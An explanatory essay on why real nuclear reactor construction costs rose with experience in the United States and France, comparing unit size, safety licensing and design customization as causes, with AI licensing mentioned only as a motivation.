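# Negative learning in nuclear power: whether unit size, safety licensing or customization caused it, and what follows for licensing frontier AI

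## What is negative learning, and how is the cost of a reactor measured?

Negative learning is a rise in the real unit cost of a technology as producers build more of it. Economists use the term mainly for nuclear power stations. In the United States and France, later reactors cost more than earlier ones even after adjusting for inflation, while solar panels, wind turbines and gas turbines became cheaper. Researchers disagree about whether the cause was the size of the plants, safety rules that kept changing, or building almost every plant to a different design. The cause also matters for proposals to license another young technology, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If licensing helped make reactors larger and more expensive, it might have a similar effect on AI.

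### The experience curve

Learning by doing is the idea that firms get better at making a thing by making it. Welders make fewer mistakes and managers order parts in time. Designers learn too. For example, after its first designs, General Electric cut the number of external loops that recirculate water through its boiling water reactor from five to two (Benson 2022, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*).

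The usual way to put this into numbers is the experience curve, or Wright's curve, after the engineer who described it for aircraft in the 1930s:

$$C = aX^{-b}$$

Here *C* is the cost of a unit, *X* is the cumulative amount built so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Each time *X* doubles, cost changes by the same factor, 2 to the power of minus *b*. The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling:

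$$LR = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

A *b* of about 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. If *b* is below zero, the learning rate is negative and cost climbs. (Some authors write the exponent without the minus sign, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does, and then a negative *b* means falling cost.)

Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 per kilowatt.

| Doublings | Units built | Cost at a learning rate of 20% | Cost at a learning rate of −115% |
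|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $800 | $2,150 |
| 2 | 4 | $640 | $4,620 |
| 3 | 8 | $512 | $9,940 |

The last column uses the rate that *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated for the American industry. For comparison, Benson cites a literature survey's mean learning rates of 23% for solar panels, 15% for gas turbines and 12% for wind turbines.

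The learning rate depends on what *X* counts. Most energy studies count cumulative capacity, in megawatts. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, point out that this mixes the effect of building more units with that of building bigger ones. If a country has built ten 500-megawatt reactors and then builds five 1,000-megawatt ones, its capacity doubles, but its crews have built only 50% more reactors. Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculate a learning rate per doubling of the number of units, after removing the effect of unit size. Researchers can also count *X* for a whole industry, one firm or one design, and the learning rate may be positive on one count and negative on another.

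### What the name suggests

Some writers use "negative learning" to mean that people got worse with practice, as the phrase suggests. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains it as getting worse at building plants over time. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) headed his account of rising French costs "Forgetting by Doing", though with a question mark.

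A fitted learning rate doesn't show whether builders learned. The curve contains only cost and cumulative output, so everything else that changed over the same years affects the estimate of *b*. Benson describes a rival reading, in which builders did learn but other forces outweighed the savings. In a made-up case, if practice cuts the cost of a given job by 10% with each doubling of output, while new requirements add 40% to the amount of work, cost per plant rises by 26% (0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26). An analyst who fitted the curve would report a learning rate of −26%, even though the workers were improving the whole time. Other factors can also inflate a positive learning rate. Greentech Media's *the problem with comparing learning rates across energy technologies* lists commodity prices, dumping by Chinese manufacturers and stronger competition as possible contributors to the fall in solar prices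 that analysts attribute to learning.

One argument for a phrase like "worsening despite doing" is that it describes costs rising as experience grew without implying that the builders forgot anything. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* raises a related objection, attributing cost trends more to national policies, institutions and engineering cultures than to technological learning, whether positive or negative.

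But "despite" also implies that experience did not itself raise costs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Fuel Cycle Cost Basis Report* (2023) distinguishes the learning of constructors from what it calls regulatory learning. As more reactors are built and run, regulators find out how the systems behave together and where extra safety measures may be needed, and they tend to tighten standards as a result. If that is what happened, building and running reactors was part of the cause of rising costs, though not because anybody became less skilled. "Negative learning" is still the usual term, and it is harmless if it is used only to describe the trend and not to explain it.

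A second ambiguity is whether "negative learning" refers to a single project or a series of plants. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) applies the term to single projects, such as Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor, where the people involved kept discovering that the job was harder, slower and more expensive than they had thought. That is a cost overrun, a gap between one plant's estimate and its final bill. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that writers on nuclear power use "cost escalation" for both an overrun and a rise from one plant to the next. An overrun can occur without such a rise. If every plant runs 50% over budget but each budget is smaller than the last, the experience curve still slopes down.

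### Cost per kilowatt, overnight cost and lead time

Reactors differ in size, so analysts divide construction cost by electrical capacity. A plant of 1,000 megawatts, or one million kilowatts, that costs $5 billion comes to $5,000 per kilowatt. This measure does not reflect how much of the year a plant runs. The claim of negative learning in nuclear power is about building reactors, not operating them. Idaho National Laboratory finds clear evidence that American operators learned to run their plants for more of the year, but calls the evidence on construction inconclusive.

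Costs from different years also have to be adjusted for inflation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4*, significant inflation began in the early 1970s, while many plants were under construction. Even an identical plant would therefore have cost more each year in current dollars. To correct for this, analysts convert costs into the prices of a single year and call the result real cost. If they use a general price index, real cost still includes any rise in construction wages or steel prices beyond general inflation.

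Most of the studies use overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and so accrued no interest during construction. According to Benson, it includes materials, manufactured components, construction equipment, labour, engineering, land and permit fees. Researchers can use it to compare a plant financed at 4% with one financed at 12%, although Gilbert and colleagues object that nobody can build a reactor overnight.

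The expenses that overnight cost excludes depend largely on lead time, the time from the first pouring of foundation concrete to commercial operation. Benson calculates that lead time averages 7.4 years worldwide. According to Imperial College London's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever*, decision-makers who rely on overnight cost assume that a plant will be built on time, usually within five years.

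If a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, the owner might borrow the money at 7% a year and spend $1 billion at the end of each year for five years. The first billion accrues four years of interest and the last accrues none, so the total cost at opening is about $5.75 billion. Spreading the same spending over ten years, at half a billion a year, raises the total to about $6.9 billion, a fifth more, even though the overnight cost is still $5 billion.

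A delay adds less interest when spending is spread evenly over the longer schedule, because much of the money is spent late. If the builders instead finish in five years and the plant then stands idle for another five, the whole $5.75 billion keeps gathering interest and grows to about $8.1 billion. Diablo Canyon, a plant on the Californian coast, had such a delay. Benson recounts that construction began in 1968 and was effectively complete in 1973, but the plant could not enter commercial operation until 1985, after major work to protect it against earthquakes.

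Real delays usually raise overnight cost too. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes the fixed daily cost of keeping thousands of people and expensive machines on site, whether or not the job advances. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites a 1987 federal estimate that labour made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a large American reactor. When an inspector rejects a weld or a designer changes a drawing, the owner pays for the first job, its removal and the second job, and also loses time. Benson reports a correlation of 0.48 between overnight cost and lead time across the world's reactors. This is consistent with delay raising cost, but it would also appear if difficult plants were both slow and expensive to build.

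The share of a reactor's cost that goes to interest therefore varies widely. Benson puts financing at around 17% of capital cost under ideal conditions, and Gilbert and colleagues quote a range of 12% to 54% of total upfront cost.

### Who builds a reactor

In the United States the customer is a utility, the electricity company that will own the plant. A vendor designs and supplies the reactor and the steam-making equipment around it. An architect-engineer designs the rest of the plant and often manages construction, and contractors do the work on site. A regulator, first the Atomic Energy Commission and since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, grants the licences and inspects the work. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* names four competing American vendors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox. By Benson's count, about 20 architect-engineers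 adapted the vendors' designs to the wishes of different utilities. France had one vendor, Framatome, and one national utility, EDF, which did its own architect-engineering.

When many parties are involved in building a reactor, one firm can learn without any saving reaching the firm that pays. Idaho National Laboratory describes a 1986 federal study that found real costs fell with experience at utilities that managed their own construction, but where an outside contractor was in charge, the contractor's experience made no difference to the plant's cost. A later economic study, also cited by the laboratory, attributed this to the market power of experienced construction firms, which were scarce enough to charge high prices and keep the savings as profit. A flat or rising cost to the utility is therefore weak evidence about how the skill of the people on site changed.

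### Three explanations and what each predicts

Wilson and colleagues call a technology lumpy if it comes in large, expensive units that buyers cannot divide, and granular if it comes in small, cheap units that they can add a few at a time. Most technologies fall somewhere between. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity is typically one reactor, while a gigawatt of solar capacity is about 2.5 million 400-watt panels, each a chance to do the job slightly better. Gas turbines are big machines too, but they offer far more repetition than reactors. When Benson wrote, General Electric had installed over 1,100 turbines of a single class, while the company and its licensees had built 99 commercial boiling water reactors in six decades, to several different designs.

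The first explanation starts from this lumpiness. Grubler argues that French planners expected savings from ever larger reactors, but that these were more complex to design and build, so costs rose instead. If size is the cause, costs should rise wherever utilities build large reactors, whether regulators are strict or lenient. Defenders of this explanation still have to show why costs rose, however, because building few reactors would only slow learning and leave costs roughly flat. For the tenth reactor to cost more than the first, reactors must have grown larger or become harder to build in some other way.

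New safety requirements raise costs directly by adding concrete, cable, documents and inspections. A backfit (a change that a regulator requires in a plant already approved, under construction or running) can also mean tearing out finished work. If licensing caused negative learning, costs should climb after the rules tighten, climb most for plants half built at the time, and stay fairly level where the rules were stable, even if the reactors there were just as big.

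Pielke describes the customization argument, which is that American vendors produced dozens of distinct designs, so each plant was in effect the first of its kind. On this view, costs should fall where one team builds the same design repeatedly, and the design's size should matter little. Customization, like size, explains why costs failed to fall better than it explains why they rose. A firm that starts afresh with each plant has a beginner's costs each time, which are high but need not grow.

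Unit size, safety licensing and customization probably add to one another's effects. A bigger plant takes longer to build, so it is exposed to more years of rule changes. When every plant is different, a new rule needs a new engineering solution at each site, whereas a standard fleet could reuse one solution. Licensing may also lead owners to order larger reactors, if a licence costs about as much for a small reactor as for a large one. In the United States in the 1970s, reactors were growing, rules were tightening and designs varied from site to site, so American cost data alone cannot separate the three explanations.

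## How far did reactor costs rise in the United States and France?

### The American rise

In a dataset of reactor costs from seven countries, American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost about $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars. The most expensive later ones cost roughly nine to eleven times as much. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compare the first American unit with the last, rather than the cheapest with the most expensive, and get a factor of seven.

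The rise in costs looks different depending on whether plants are sorted by construction start or by opening date. Diablo Canyon, begun in 1968 and opened in 1985, is early by the first measure and late by the second. Costs vary widely even among plants begun at the same time, because one may have been running for years when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 while another was still half built.

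The top of the range is higher when interest is included. In the American figures that Koomey and Hultman compiled on that basis, and Grubler plotted, the most expensive plants to open in 1989 and 1990 cost $13,807 and $12,412 per kilowatt respectively, in 1994 dollars.

The learning rate of −115% comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues, who plotted the overnight cost of 107 American plants against the country's cumulative nuclear capacity. In *Nuclear Power*, a review of their work, Van Doren dates the plants to 1967–1978. Those must be the years construction began, because American reactors were still opening in 1990.

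A rate of −115% means that cost rose by 115% with each doubling of capacity, not with each year or each new plant. A young industry doubles its capacity after a few plants, while a mature one needs dozens more. Three doublings at this rate multiply cost by about ten, which is roughly the whole American rise. But going from the first plant to the 107th takes almost seven doublings, which would multiply cost by more than 150, so the rate can't have held from the first plant onwards. It summarizes a period in which capacity grew several-fold while costs rose steeply, and it is a poor guide to what the next plant would cost.

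Much of the experience that cumulative capacity represents also came too late for builders to use. Construction took 108 months on average in Koomey and Hultman's American sample. At that pace, a plant begun in 1970 would open in 1979, after work had started on all 107 plants. Many builders therefore began before anyone had finished a comparable plant.

An average over all plants could hide falling costs within particular designs. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four standard American reactor designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed, the point at which an international guideline for cost estimates assumes that costs fall by 6% per doubling. Costs rose in all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth. This is fairly strong evidence that repeating a reactor model was not enough to bring costs down. It is weaker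 evidence about repeating a whole plant, because plants with the same reactor model still differed in the rest of their design.

Studies that allow for other influences differ on whether experience lowered costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013) tabulate several in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, conference slides based on their paper. Komanoff estimated in 1981 that cost fell by 7% with each doubling of experience. Zimmerman in 1982 put the saving at 11.8% for the first unit of experience and 4% for the second. Cooper found in 2010 that cost rose with the builder's experience. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque conclude that there is no consensus, and Komanoff and Zimmerman warned that the effects of experience and time were hard to separate. A learning rate of −115% is compatible with any of these results.

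### One utility, one supplier and three sizes

France organized its programme very differently. It had a single utility, EDF, and a single vendor, Framatome. One government commission, PEON, made the main technical choices, and ministers then endorsed them. Many of the people involved belonged to the same small corps of state engineers and moved between the industry ministry, EDF and the CEA, the state's nuclear research body.

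In 1970 this group settled a long argument by dropping the gas-cooled reactor that the CEA had developed and adopting American pressurized water reactors designed by Westinghouse. When the oil crisis came in 1973, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced orders for about 13 gigawatts within two years. From then on EDF ordered reactors in large batches and allowed design changes only between batches. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF for much of this period, recalled telling engineers who proposed a clever improvement, "OK, put it on file, this will be for the next series".

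The rules were stable mainly because nobody outside this group could change them. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which French safety regulators acted independently of the government and the nuclear organizations. France created its independent regulator in 2006, four years after the last of these reactors entered commercial service.

EDF built 58 pressurized water reactors in three sizes. The first 34, of about 900 megawatts, came in three series called CP0, CP1 and CP2, which had the same capacity but different cooling systems. Then came 20 reactors of about 1,300 megawatts. EDF chose the larger size chiefly because it expected economies of scale to offset rising costs. The first eight of these, the P4 series, used a Westinghouse design, and the other twelve, the P'4 series, replaced much of it with French engineering. The last four, the N4 series of about 1,450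 megawatts, were the first with an entirely French design. (The still larger EPR, begun at Flamanville in 2007, belongs to a later generation.)

By the early 1980s France had ordered too many reactors. In 1973 PEON forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. Orders fell from five or six reactors a year to about two, and after 1986 EDF ordered only two more. To keep factories and design teams occupied, EDF spread the remaining work over more years. Average construction time, measured to first grid connection, doubled from 63 months for CP0 to 126 months for N4.

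### How Grubler reconstructed French costs

For decades French reactor costs were effectively secret. In 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin commissioned a study of the economics of the nuclear industry. The study's appendices, published in 2000, gave EDF's construction spending for each year but not for each reactor. In a 2009 report, which he developed into a journal article in 2010, Grubler tried to work out the cost per kilowatt from these yearly totals.

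He began with the construction start and finish dates that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes for each reactor. He then assumed that spending on a reactor follows a triangle, rising to a peak and then falling, as it roughly did at two of the early French plants. This let him estimate how much of each reactor EDF built each year. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor on which EDF did a tenth of the work in 1980 counts as 100 megawatts built in 1980. He then added up the megawatts built each year across all reactors and divided that year's spending by the total to get an average cost per kilowatt.

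By his best estimate, cost rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990, all in 1998 francs. For the last reactors, built after 1990, he estimated 14,500 francs, about 3.5 times the 1974 figure. To test the result, he repeated the calculation 24 ways, combining two sources for the spending, three definitions of when construction ended and four spending patterns. Cost rose by a factor of between 3 and 4.2 in all of them.

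These checks cover Grubler's assumptions about timing, but he points out himself that the method works only for years when EDF was building a lot. Before 1974 and after 1990, the fractions added up to only 100 or 200 megawatts a year, so a small error in allocating the spending could change the cost per kilowatt enormously. He therefore used a single average for all the years after 1990, and that average is one of the two numbers in his famous ratio.

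### The auditors' figures

*Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire*, published in January 2012 by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, gives construction costs for each pair of reactors, using figures from EDF. The auditors couldn't reconcile the figures with the company's accounts, because EDF had changed its accounting rules too often since 1969, but they found them consistent with EDF's old internal documents and called them the best available.

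The first pair of reactors, at Fessenheim, cost €836 per kilowatt in 2010 euros, and the last, at Civaux, cost €1,251. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared these two pairs and concluded that costs had risen by a factor of 1.5. They put the average increase at 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% using Grubler's estimates.

A factor of 1.5 probably understates the rise. Chooz, the first pair of the N4 series, opened two years before Civaux and cost €1,635 per kilowatt, almost twice as much as Fessenheim. Averages for each series depend less on the choice of plant. In the table below, the audit figures are averages weighted by capacity, and Grubler's are his later estimates for each series, from *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012). The numbers in brackets are an index with the first series at 100.

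| Series | Size (MW) | Reactors | Grubler, 1998 francs per kW | Cour des comptes, 2010 euros per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 4,900 (100) | 874 (100) |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 5,500 (112) | 1,066 (122) |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 6,500 (133) | 1,124 (129) |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 6,900 (141) | 1,276 (146) |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 8,400 (171) | 1,219 (139) |
| N4 | 1,450 | 4 | 11,000–13,300 (224–271) | 1,442 (165) |

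The two sets of figures agree well up to the first 1,300-megawatt reactors, when both show costs had risen by a little over 40%. They differ for the last sixteen reactors.

### Why the two French series differ

One reason is that the headline ratios compare different things. Grubler's factor of 3.5 is the ratio of the average for the years after 1990 to the figure for 1974 alone. When he averaged by reactor series, his estimates rose by a factor of only 2.7, or 2.2 without the second reactor at Civaux.

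Grubler's method seems to have gone most wrong on Civaux 2. He estimated the reactor's cost at 20,200 francs per kilowatt, by far the highest in France, with an uncertainty range from 10,100 to 20,900. In the audit figures, the Civaux pair cost 23% less than the Chooz pair. The error probably arose because Civaux 2 was the last reactor under construction, so the calculation assigned to it whatever EDF was still spending at the end of the programme.

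The two sources also count different costs. Grubler's spending data included interest during construction, while the audit figures for each pair leave out interest, engineering and the expenses of preparing a plant to operate. Interest adds most to the cost of the last plants because EDF's money was tied up in them for longer before they produced electricity. The Cour des comptes calculated an average of 3.2 years for the whole fleet, 7.6 years for Civaux and 10 years for Chooz. At the auditors' real interest rate of 4.5%, that adds about 15% to the cost of a typical plant, 40% at Civaux and 55% at Chooz. If the fleet average holds for the CP0 reactors, the last series cost about 2.1 times as much as the first with interest included, rather than 1.65 times, which is close to Grubler's lower figure of 2.2.

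Interest on the last four reactors is a poor measure of how well they were built, though, because EDF deliberately delayed opening them when it already had too much capacity, and a new control system had failed at the design stage. The audit figures are a better guide to whether reactors became more expensive to build.

The auditors had only totals for engineering and pre-operation expenses, which came to about €10.4 billion, an eighth of the fleet's overnight cost. If the entirely new N4 design took more than its share of the engineering hours, the true rise was somewhat larger than 1.65 times.

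### Did costs fall within a series?

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also used the new data to test whether costs fell with experience. They related the cost per megawatt of each of the 29 reactor pairs to its size, its lead time, two measures of how reliably it later ran, and three counts of experience: all the reactors EDF had completed, those of the same size, and those in the same series.

Ordinary regression couldn't separate these influences because size, lead time and total experience had all risen together. The correlation between size and total experience was 0.87. So the two economists used principal component regression, which combines variables that move together into a few composite variables and estimates the effect of those. They found that cost rose with size, lead time and total experience, and fell with experience of the same size and type. They concluded that larger reactors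 were the main cause of the French rise and that standardization had saved money.

The second finding has become the standard argument for repeating a design. Each additional completed reactor of the same type is associated with costs about 0.6% lower, and each additional one of the same size with costs about 0.5% lower, but each additional reactor of any kind is associated with costs 1.2% higher. A new reactor in an existing series adds one to all three counts, so the net effect is an increase of only about 0.1% (1.2 − 0.5 − 0.6). The model therefore predicts roughly flat costs within a series while costs in general rise, which is a benefit of standardization but not the steady decline that "learning" suggests.

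The estimate is also fragile. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque let each series have its own cost level in an ordinary regression, the effect of experience within a type was indistinguishable from zero. Their appendix also gives 15 of the 29 pairs costs that differ from those in the audit report. Tricastin 3 and 4, for example, appear at €1,247 per kilowatt instead of €822. The discrepancies are between plants of the same series, so they hardly affect comparisons between series. But if the regression used these values, they could well affect the estimate, which depends on the order of costs within a series.

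Reactors on the same site also share some installations, and the cost of the first pair usually includes them. At Tricastin the first pair cost €1,191 per kilowatt and the second €822. At Dampierre the figures were €1,172 and €875. The model has no variable for shared installations, so a fall of this kind looks like learning even if nobody learned anything.

Comparing only the first pair at each site avoids the problem. In the CP1 series, the first pairs at the four sites cost between €1,172 and €1,247, with no trend. In the P4 series, the first pair, at Paluel, cost €1,531, and the first pair at the next site, Saint-Alban, cost 26% less. In the P'4 series, the first pair, at Cattenom, cost €1,358, and the next, at Belleville, cost 16% less. Shared installations can't explain either drop. Costs then crept up again. Flamanville cost more than Saint-Alban, and the last P'4 sites, Penly and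 Golfech, cost more than Belleville. The pattern looks like a one-time saving once the first plant of a new design is finished, with little further gain.

This may be why people read the same numbers so differently. The French group Global Chance, which cites the audit reports, concludes that nuclear power did not get the cost reductions usually expected from industrial learning, and that is right for the fleet as a whole. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque are also right that repeating a design helped, at least for the second plant.

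### What France can show about causes

Nobody disputes that real costs rose in both countries, or that they rose much more steeply in the United States. By Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's measure, the last unit cost seven times as much as the first in the United States and 1.5 times as much in France. Even Grubler's high estimate for the last French reactors was only 14,500 francs per kilowatt, or about $2,450 at the 1998 exchange rate. The most expensive American plant cost more than five times as much per kilowatt. Both figures include interest.

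France had none of the features that people most often blame for the rise in American costs. It didn't have many utilities and architect-engineers each wanting something different, or a regulator at odds with the industry, and public opposition had little effect on construction. French costs still rose by about two-thirds from the first series of reactors to the last, so costs can rise without those features. The features may still explain much of the difference between the two countries' cost increases. Pielke goes further and calls the American increase a policy choice, since some other countries avoided anything like it. Comparing France with the United States can't show how much each feature contributed, because the two countries differed in all of them.

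France's stable institutions do not rule out safety as a cause of rising costs, because EDF could add safety features to each new series without a public fight over the rules. Grubler thinks these features had little effect on cost. He infers this from the designers' main motives, which were larger output, more French components and technological leadership, but he did not estimate what the changes cost. The auditors name stricter regulations as one reason for the rise but give no amount either. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the more expensive reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns and lost less output to faults, which is consistent with some of the extra spending having improved safety. But these results measure how the plants ran and are only indirect evidence of what the rules required.

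The audit figures weaken one of Grubler's explanations. He cited the difference between the P4 and P'4 series as evidence that replacing Westinghouse's engineering with French engineering had raised costs. His estimates rose 22% from P4 to P'4, but the audit figures fell 4%.

The French figures also fit poorly with the claim that larger reactors were the main cause. The biggest increase from one series to the next was 22%, between CP0 and CP1, which were both 900 megawatts. The move from 900 to 1,300 megawatts added about 14%, and the move to 1,450 megawatts another 18%. Between the first and last of the three 900-megawatt series, average cost rose by 29% on the audit figures and 33% on Grubler's.

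## Does the large size of each reactor explain the rise?

Defenders of the size explanation argue that builders learn slowly from any technology that comes in large units, and that making the units even larger adds costs. Comparing the French 900-megawatt reactors with the 1,300-megawatt ones tests only the second claim, because even the 900-megawatt reactors, the smallest in the series, were large.

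### How size could raise costs

A country that wants 100 gigawatts of capacity can build 100 one-gigawatt reactors or install 250 million 400-watt solar panels. Counting from the first unit, the number built doubles 6.6 times for the reactors and about 28 times for the panels. The table shows how far costs would fall if every technology had a learning rate of 20%. It includes a 300-megawatt reactor because several companies now want to sell "small modular reactors" of about that size.

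| Unit | Units in 100 gigawatts | Doublings from the first unit | Cost of the last unit if the first costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-gigawatt reactor | 100 | 6.6 | 23 |
| 300-megawatt reactor | 333 | 8.4 | 15 |
| 400-watt solar panel | 250 million | 27.9 | 0.2 |

The advantage of small units comes almost entirely at the start. Growing from 1 gigawatt of capacity to 100 takes 6.6 doublings, whether the units are panels or reactors. Panels also go through 21 earlier doublings before the first gigawatt, while the whole industry is still smaller than one reactor. Those early doublings are cheap, since going from 50 panels to 100 means buying only 50 more panels. Going from 50 reactors to 100 costs $250 billion, at $5 billion each.

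The number of units therefore limits how far costs can fall, but it doesn't set the learning rate. If reactor builders had saved 20% with each doubling, the hundredth reactor would have cost less than a quarter as much as the first. Counting units also exaggerates the difference in experience between panel makers and reactor builders, because factory workers don't learn something new from every panel, and a welder on a single reactor makes similar joints many times.

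By the same count, the 99 boiling water reactors of General Electric and its licensees amount to 6.6 doublings, and the company's more than 1,100 F-class gas turbines to about 10. These turbines are large, with outputs in the hundreds of megawatts. In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Benson points out that high sales let the company repeat each turbine design often while still offering variety. The company advertised 21 models, many in two versions for different electricity grids, and claimed sales of over 3,000 of its smaller B-class and E-class machines. The 99 reactors belong to seven product lines, and only four of the reactors use the design that Benson considers the first truly standardized one.

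Turbines and panels also come from factories, while crews build most of a reactor on site. A factory keeps the same workforce in the same controlled conditions, but a construction site may hire a new crew, which may not benefit from what the last one learned. Benson cites an engineering firm's estimate that equipment made off site accounted for about 21% of the base cost of a typical American pressurized water reactor of the 1980s. If a doubling of output had made that equipment 20% cheaper and the site work hadn't improved, the plant would have become only about 4% cheaper.

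Solar power offers some evidence that where work is done affects how fast its cost falls. Panels made up 74% of the cost of a German rooftop system in 2007 but 39% in 2019, because their price fell faster than the other costs. Benson cites a median learning rate of 20% for panels and an estimate of 11% for the rest of the installation. The other costs still fell, though, so site work can explain slow learning more easily than it can explain rising costs.

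A large plant also requires many subcontractors, each of whom may have to wait for another to finish. According to the US Energy Information Administration's 1986 study *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, when a schedule lengthens, the owner may pay workers to stand idle between tasks, or lay them off and later pay to rehire them. Repeated delays may also lower the morale and productivity of those who stay. Slow construction also meant that American builders had to wait longer to learn from one another's plants.

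Cooling gives a more direct reason for a larger reactor to cost more per kilowatt. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the plant must remove this decay heat to avoid damage. The amount of heat grows with the volume of the core, while heat leaves the vessel through its surface. Doubling the radius produces roughly eight times the heat but only four times the surface, so each square metre has to pass twice as much. As reactors grew, designers needed more powerful and elaborate emergency cooling systems. The added cost also depended on how reliable regulators required those systems to be, so this part of the size explanation overlaps with the one based on safety rules.

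### Comparisons with other technologies

Wilson and colleagues plotted the learning rates of various energy technologies against the size of their units. Technologies with smaller units learned faster, whether the researchers counted doublings in capacity or in the number of units. But size accounted for only about a third of the variation by either measure. Nuclear power and flue gas desulphurization, which removes sulphur from power station exhaust, stood out with negative rates.

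Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, collected published learning rates for 41 technologies, from home appliances to dams. They found that the learning rate fell by 1.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in unit size, and that size accounted for 22% of the variation. Their fitted line gives a rate of about 11% for a 100-megawatt unit, which implies a little under 10% for a one-gigawatt reactor. On this evidence, reactor costs should still have fallen, though slowly, whereas American costs rose by 115% per doubling.

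The correlation may also partly reflect differences between kinds of product. Technologies that consume energy, such as appliances, had an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 10% for those that supply it, and made up eight of the ten technologies with rates above 20%. An air conditioner differs from a power station in much more than size. Sweerts and colleagues question whether they can compare rates across such different categories, and note that the underlying studies used different methods. The choice of studies matters a great deal for nuclear power. The two lowest rates in their collection were 1% for hydroelectric power and −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage, so the rate they used for nuclear power must have been positive.

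Larger units do not necessarily raise costs. Coal plants were lumpy too, but according to research that Wilson and colleagues cite, building larger ones explains almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Utilities therefore had a reasonable precedent for ordering ever larger reactors in the 1960s.

Data on cost overruns fit the size explanation somewhat better. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent compared the budgets and final costs of 401 electricity projects in a series of papers in 2014. The average overruns, as Gilbert and colleagues report them, were:

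| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 117% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 71% |
| Thermal plants, including coal and gas | 13% |
| Wind farms | 8% |
| Solar facilities | 1% |

A few reactors with very large overruns pull up the nuclear average. The median reactor ran 65% over budget, while the worst quarter ran more than 179% over. Still, more than 97% of the reactors cost more than planned, so a typical reactor was a much riskier project than a typical wind farm.

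The size of the whole project can't explain the rise, because coal and gas plants are large projects too. In a set of 350 power projects, Wilson and colleagues found that overruns tended to be worse at larger nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants but milder at larger solar and wind farms. A big solar farm consists of thousands of identical small installations, so its builders can correct a mistake in the first row before they reach the second. The important factor seems to be whether builders can divide the project into repeated parts.

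Overruns are weaker evidence about negative learning, however, because they measure each plant's cost against its own budget, not against the cost of earlier plants. Also, 133 of the sample's 180 reactors are in the United States and France, the two countries where costs rose most clearly.

### Savings from scale and the cost of delay

Engineers expected large reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt because a plant with twice the output doesn't need twice as many control rooms or twice as long a fence. American data offer some support for this, but only among reactors that took equally long to build.

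The Energy Information Administration studied plants begun between 1966 and 1977 and estimated that a 25% larger reactor would cost 12% less per kilowatt if it took no longer to build. But a 25% larger reactor took 18% longer to build, and plants that took 18% longer cost 22% more. Multiplying the two effects gives a cost per kilowatt about 7% higher for the larger reactor (0.88 × 1.22 ≈ 1.07).

Cantor and Hewlett, who had both worked on the federal study, reached a similar result in *The economics of nuclear power* (1988). According to Canterbery's *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, they found that doubling a plant's size cut overnight cost by 47%, while Komanoff had found a saving of 13%, and in both studies longer construction time offset most of the gain. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque instead list Cantor and Hewlett's estimate as a small net increase in cost, 0.13% for every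 1% of extra size, once lead time is included.

Other American studies disagree about whether larger reactors saved any money in the first place, and together they don't suggest that utilities saved much. Mooz found economies of scale in one study but not in a second with more data. Zimmerman found that cost per kilowatt rose with size, and McCabe found no statistically significant effect. Krautmann and Solow (1988), in *Economies of Scale in Nuclear Power Generation*, concluded that larger reactors were unlikely to reduce the cost of nuclear power, and that several reactors at one plant were more efficient than a single reactor for producing a large output.

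The federal figures suggest that larger reactors caused only a small part of the rise in costs. Plants begun in 1974 and 1975 had an average overnight cost of $2,346 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, 3.8 times the $623 for plants begun in 1966 and 1967. If the relationship between size and cost held over a wider range, doubling reactor size would have raised cost per kilowatt by only about 25%. With size, lead time and the other measured factors held constant, cost still rose by about 9% for each year that construction started later, which is enough to double it in eight years.

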